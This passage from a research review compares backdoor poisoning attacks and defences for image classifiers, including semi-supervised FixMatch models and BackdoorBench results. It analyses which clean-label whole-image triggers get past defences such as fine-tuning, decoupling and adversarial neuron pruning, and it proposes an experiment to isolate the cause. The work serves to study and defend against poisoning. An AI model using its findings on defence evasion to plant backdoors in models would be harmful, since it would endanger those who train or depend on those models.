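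The amount of poison may partly explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues, like Gao, Bai and colleagues, poisoned a quarter of the target class, while Zhao and Wressnegger report poisoning half of it. Zhu and colleagues give a poisoning rate of 10%, which in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 would be the entire target class.

Zhao and Wressnegger also measured how much of the poison lost its labels under decoupling, which removes half of all labels. Decoupling removed the labels from 50.5% of clean-label poisoned images, about what random selection would achieve, and from 85.5% of those poisoned by BadNets, which uses false labels. But against a blended trigger that also used false labels, it removed the labels from only 41.9% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Zhao and Wressnegger used twice as much dirty-label poison as Huang and colleagues, which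 may have made the trigger harder to keep out of the model.

The most relevant clean-label test used an attack that adds a wave pattern over the whole image, without distorting the image first. Zhu and colleagues report that decoupling reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, but on the larger photographs of ImageNet the rate rose from 89.2% to 98.5%. The Victim and Beneficiary method brought it below 0.2% on both datasets.

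### How semi-supervised learning can both remove and admit a backdoor

Adaptive splitting starts with almost the same data as the victim in Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack, with a hundred trusted images and a large poisoned pool whose labels the model does not use. With ReMixMatch, attack success under adaptive splitting was at most 1.4% in four tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 84.3% against the same algorithm, although it poisoned only 100 images, compared with about 2,500 in the dirty-label attacks on adaptive splitting.

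Most of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the type of poison. Three of the four tests of adaptive splitting used dirty-label poison, which no longer teaches the model a false association once the model relabels it correctly. The fourth used distorted images with a small patch. Shejwalkar and colleagues put a robust whole-image trigger on ordinary images of the target class, so every correct pseudo-label helped the attack. The two studies also differ in other ways, such as the network and training length, but those differences seem unlikely to reverse the result.

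Adaptive splitting would probably fail against that poison. An undistorted image of a ship with a faint trigger should have a low loss once the model recognises ships, so the first two stages could restore its label. In the trial that follows, its loss has little room to fall, so it would look clean there too. If it stayed in the unlabelled pool, the model would label it "ship" anyway.

Gao, Bai and colleagues tested one attack aimed at the semi-supervised part of their defence. They optimised a trigger to make poisoned images resemble the target class in a trained network's features, so that the model would relabel them as that class. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time without the defence and 1.5% with it. They attribute the failure to the trigger not transferring from the network on which they optimised it. DeHiB had a similar weakness. An attacker who starts with images of the target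 class does not need a trigger that makes them resemble it.

No attack or defence paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this simpler poison against these methods. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tests its own dataset-splitting method against eleven attacks, three of them clean-label, but those three were not chosen to exploit a final semi-supervised training stage. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* studies poison in the unlabelled data, but none of these methods is among the four existing defences it compares.

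Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, discards suspicious images along with their labels instead of relabelling them. It deliberately trains a strongly backdoored model to find the poison, then trains a new model on the remaining images. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, HARVEY found 99.9% of the label-consistent poison and reduced attack success from 100% to 0.5%, with 93.5% clean accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger also tried returning the discarded images without labels and using MixMatch for the final training. This took six times as long and lowered attack success from 0.6–1.2% to 0.1–0.5%, but all four attacks in that comparison were dirty-label. With clean-label poison, returning the poisoned images to training could restore the backdoor.

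## Whether the missing labels or the trigger defeats the defences

Decoupling sometimes failed against clean-label poison even though every training image had a label, so missing labels may not be why other defences failed on semi-supervised models. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning, distillation and anti-backdoor learning on models trained mostly without labels, and they used a faint whole-image trigger on images of the target class. Both choices differ from the usual supervised tests, and either could explain why most of the backdoor survived.

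Adapting a defence to pseudo-labels might rescue it if the training method causes the failure, but a defence that the trigger defeats would fail even on a fully labelled dataset.

### The experiment that would decide

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would poison one set of images and train the same network on it in three ways: ordinary supervised training, supervised training with strong augmentation, and FixMatch. The middle model is necessary because FixMatch differs from ordinary training in both its augmentation and the source of its labels. Each defence would then run on all three models with the same clean images. If $A$ is the attack success rate after the defence, the difference between FixMatch and ordinary training splits into two parts:

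$$A_{\text{FixMatch}} - A_{\text{ordinary}} = \big(A_{\text{FixMatch}} - A_{\text{augmented}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{augmented}} - A_{\text{ordinary}}\big)$$

The first bracket measures the effect of learning from pseudo-labels, and the second measures the effect of strong augmentation. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause of the failure | Ordinary supervised | Supervised with strong augmentation | FixMatch |
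|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Defence fails | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| Strong augmentation | Defence works | Defence fails | Defence fails |
| Pseudo-labels | Defence works | Defence works | Defence fails |

A model reacts less to images it has already learned, so either all three models should have trained on the clean images or none should have.

If a defence fails on all three models, the trigger is enough to defeat it, but semi-supervised training might also defeat it on its own. Testing this would require a trigger that the defence can normally handle and that still works on unlabelled data. Connor and Emanuele's repeated patches are a candidate. Their attack worked in both FixMatch and supervised learning, but they did not test any defences in either setting.

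### The same trigger on supervised models

Shejwalkar and colleagues have already done the first half of this experiment. They used their trigger in supervised training too, again poisoning 0.2% of the data. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 99.8% (94.5%) | 96.8% (80.2%) |
| Supervised with strong augmentation | 88.9% (94.4%) | 80.2% (80.2%) |
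| FixMatch | 88.1% (93.5%) | 91.8% (71.1%) |

On CIFAR-10, strong augmentation accounts for almost all of the difference between ordinary training and FixMatch. The two models trained with strong augmentation have backdoors of nearly equal strength, so they would make a good pair for testing defences. The match may be partly coincidence, since Shejwalkar and colleagues adjusted the trigger's strength to the dataset and algorithm and do not state which strength they used for the supervised models. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor was stronger in the FixMatch model.

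They don't report testing any defences on the supervised models. Supervised training takes a tiny fraction of FixMatch's running time, so these tests would add little time.

### Similar triggers when every image has a label

Until somebody runs it, the best substitute is a benchmark of supervised models with similar triggers. In *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues give results for four attacks, which cover every combination of patch or whole-image trigger with changed or unchanged labels. BadNets and the label-consistent attack use a small patch, while the other two cover the whole image, one with a blended cartoon and the other with a wave pattern. The wave attack is the closest to that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, because it is clean-label and its trigger repeats across the image.

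The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. The network is PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and the repairs had 2,500 clean images.

| Defence | Patch, dirty-label | Patch, clean-label | Cartoon, dirty-label | Wave pattern, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 4.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 17.5% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
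| Neural attention distillation | 4.7% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.3% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| Activation clustering | 75.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.4% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Decoupling | 2.1% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 95.6% |

Even with no labels missing, the wave pattern had a success rate above 93% against seven of the nine defences. A whole-image clean-label trigger can therefore be enough to defeat these seven.

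Neural Cleanse and decoupling stopped both patches but neither image-wide trigger, so their success seems to depend more on how much of the image the trigger covers than on the labels. Neural Cleanse also left the wave-pattern model's clean accuracy unchanged, which suggests that it detected nothing and made no repair. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and distillation stopped only the dirty-label patch, so either a clean label or an image-wide trigger was enough to defeat them.

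The two defences that stopped the wave pattern also lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning lowered it from 93.6% to 86.6%, and the repaired model classified only 49.6% of the triggered images correctly. It assigned most of the others to wrong classes other than the target. Anti-backdoor learning lowered clean accuracy to 46.1%, which is too low for the model to be useful.

The benchmark is less informative about activation clustering and spectral signatures, because even the easiest backdoor mostly survived both. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists plain spectral filters among the methods that clean-label poison defeats. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested this more directly by adding a fainter wave pattern to a randomly chosen tenth of the target class, 500 images, and keeping their labels correct. Activation clustering removed none of the poisoned images.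 Spectral signatures removed 46.4% of the poisoned images and 50.0% of the clean ones, and SPECTRE removed 39.2% and 50.1%. Discarding half the images at random would have removed more of the poison than either method did. Wrong pseudo-labels would make filtering harder, but these filters failed even with correct labels.

Other clean-label triggers also evade defences in supervised learning. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) report that their *Narcissus* attack got past the leading defences of the time, in some cases after a simple change to the attack. However, Narcissus fails on unlabelled data, so the three-way comparison cannot include it.

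### Fine-tuning and the trigger

The fine-tuning results fit the trigger explanation best. On the FixMatch model, fine-tuning lowered attack success from 88.1% to 81.5%, or 93% of its original level. In the supervised benchmark, attacks using the wave pattern and the cartoon both kept 99% of their original success rate, although the defender had 25 times as many clean images. If missing labels caused the failure, fine-tuning should have lowered attack success more on the supervised models.

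The result is very different when the poisoning rate doubles to 10%. At that rate, fine-tuning cut the wave pattern's success rate from 98.3% to 2.4%, distillation cut it to 10.7%, and fine-pruning cut it to 26.2%. But 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which for a clean-label attack is the entire target class, so the model never sees that class without the trigger.

Wu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model more if the model fits the clean images poorly. They measured this for the label-consistent attack. Before the repair, the model correctly classified 99% of the fine-tuning images at 5% poison, but only 92% at 10%. Suppose the second model still got 99% of the other nine classes right. Its accuracy $x$ on clean images of the target class then follows from

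$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1x = 0.92$$

which gives $x = 0.29$. Such a model has a great deal to learn from a few hundred clean images of the target class. By learning to recognise the class from its natural features, it may stop relying on the trigger.

In the attack on FixMatch, 98% of the target class was clean, so the model already recognised it well. A supervised model with the same amount of poison should therefore resemble the 5% case, in which fine-tuning failed. This is an extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues found that attack success after fine-tuning rises and then falls as the poisoning rate increases. However, many of their attacks at very low rates were weak even before fine-tuning, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues' trigger reached 99.8% success in supervised training with 0.2% poison.

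The available figures thus give little reason to think that the missing labels cause fine-tuning to fail. The UPure paper also reports low attack success rates for fine-tuned FixMatch models, so semi-supervised training does not always protect a backdoor from fine-tuning.

### Anti-backdoor learning and the training method

The trigger is a poor explanation for the failure of anti-backdoor learning. The defence almost completely removed the wave pattern's backdoor in BackdoorBench and in the original tests by Li and colleagues, who did not see the collapse in accuracy. In *Wicked Oddities*, attacks with randomly chosen poison generally succeeded less than 30% of the time against it. But on the FixMatch model, the defence did not weaken the backdoor at all.

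Anti-backdoor learning did not fail in the supervised tests, which suggests that a whole-image clean-label trigger is not enough to defeat it. This supports the explanation of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who attribute its failure in semi-supervised learning to strong augmentation.

The defence may also have failed because too few images were poisoned. It isolates 1% of the images, or 500 on CIFAR-10, but Shejwalkar and colleagues poisoned only 100. Even with a perfect ranking, 400 of the isolated images would be clean, and the model would then unlearn mostly clean images. Wu and colleagues repeated their supervised tests with five random seeds and found that the defence gave very unstable results at low poisoning rates, which they attribute to the fixed 1%.

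The three-way experiment would show what makes anti-backdoor learning fail. If it failed on an ordinary supervised model with 100 poisoned images, the amount of poison would be enough to cause the failure. If it worked there but failed on the supervised model with strong augmentation, the augmentation would be the cause. If it failed only on FixMatch, the cause would be the pseudo-labels.

STRIP does not fit either explanation on its own, because it worked on one FixMatch model and failed on another with the same trigger.

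### How closely the tests match

The supervised tests use far more poison than the attack on FixMatch, and mostly larger networks. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a 2024 survey with its own experiments, comes closest on the number of clean images. The survey tested 16 repairs with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. Ten per class on CIFAR-10 is the size of FixMatch's labelled set in most of the attacks by Shejwalkar and colleagues. The table compares the CIFAR-10 tests, counting poison as the wave pattern or another clean-label attack would use it:

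| Tests | Poisoned images in the target class | Network | Clean images for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 100 of 5,000 | Small WideResNet | 100 |
| BackdoorBench, 5% poison | 2,500 of 5,000 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 2,500 |
| *Wicked Oddities* | 500 of 5,000 | ResNet-18 | Not applicable |
| *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* | 500 to 5,000 of 5,000 | Four networks | 20, 100 or 1,000 |

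In the survey's experiments, distillation and two other methods based on fine-tuning lost much more accuracy when clean images were scarce. Pruning was more stable, but adversarial neuron pruning left more of the backdoor as the number of clean images fell. All of these models were supervised, so a shortage of clean images harms repairs even when the training data has labels. The blended cartoon was again among the hardest triggers to remove.

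The survey found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most repairs, which seems to contradict BackdoorBench. One possible reason is that the survey pooled eight attacks and three datasets. The sharp change for the wave pattern occurs when the poison fills the whole target class, and an average over mostly dirty-label attacks could hide that change. A percentage of the whole dataset is also a poor guide for clean-label attacks. Abad and colleagues point out that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100 amounts to only 1% of the data.

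Newer studies have not closed the gap in poisoning rates. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) tests the wave pattern with half of the target class poisoned and gives each repair method 1,000 clean images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a small WideResNet on CIFAR-10, which is closer to the networks Shejwalkar and colleagues used, but its default poisoning rate is 10%. None of these supervised tests combines a small WideResNet with 100 poisoned images and 100 clean ones.

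### How much depends on the network and the run

Changing only the network can reverse a result. With the whole target class carrying the wave pattern, BackdoorBench reports these attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 98.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.7% | 19.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
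| MobileNetV3-Large | 98.7% | 2.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% |
| VGG-19 | 99.8% | 98.2% | Not run | 99.8% |

Adversarial neuron pruning looked like the most promising repair for a semi-supervised model, but it left most of the backdoor in MobileNet. MobileNet showed the same weakness across the survey's attacks. A researcher who compared a supervised ResNet with a semi-supervised WideResNet could therefore mistake an effect of the architecture for an effect of the missing labels.

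Clean accuracy also needs a fair baseline. *TARE* (2026) examined BackdoorBench's public results and found that fine-tuning and distillation tend to bring models to about the same accuracy wherever they started. Models whose accuracy had ranged over 31.0 percentage points ended within 3.5 points of each other. For example, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the fully poisoned wave-pattern model from 84.5% to 90.8%, but that gain partly reflects how badly the poison had damaged the model. *TARE* proposes comparing each repaired model with a twin that was never poisoned. The three-way experiment would need such a twin for each training method, because supervised and semi-supervised models start from different accuracies.

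Most of this evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. On a vision transformer, a different kind of network, fine-tuning reduced the wave pattern's success rate from 92.6% to 0.8% but also cut clean accuracy from 87.0% to 44.5%.

The main BackdoorBench tables use a single random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with five seeds, most results changed little, but those for Neural Cleanse varied widely because it detected the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others. A difference of a few points between two single runs would therefore not be enough to show whether the missing labels or the trigger defeats a defence.
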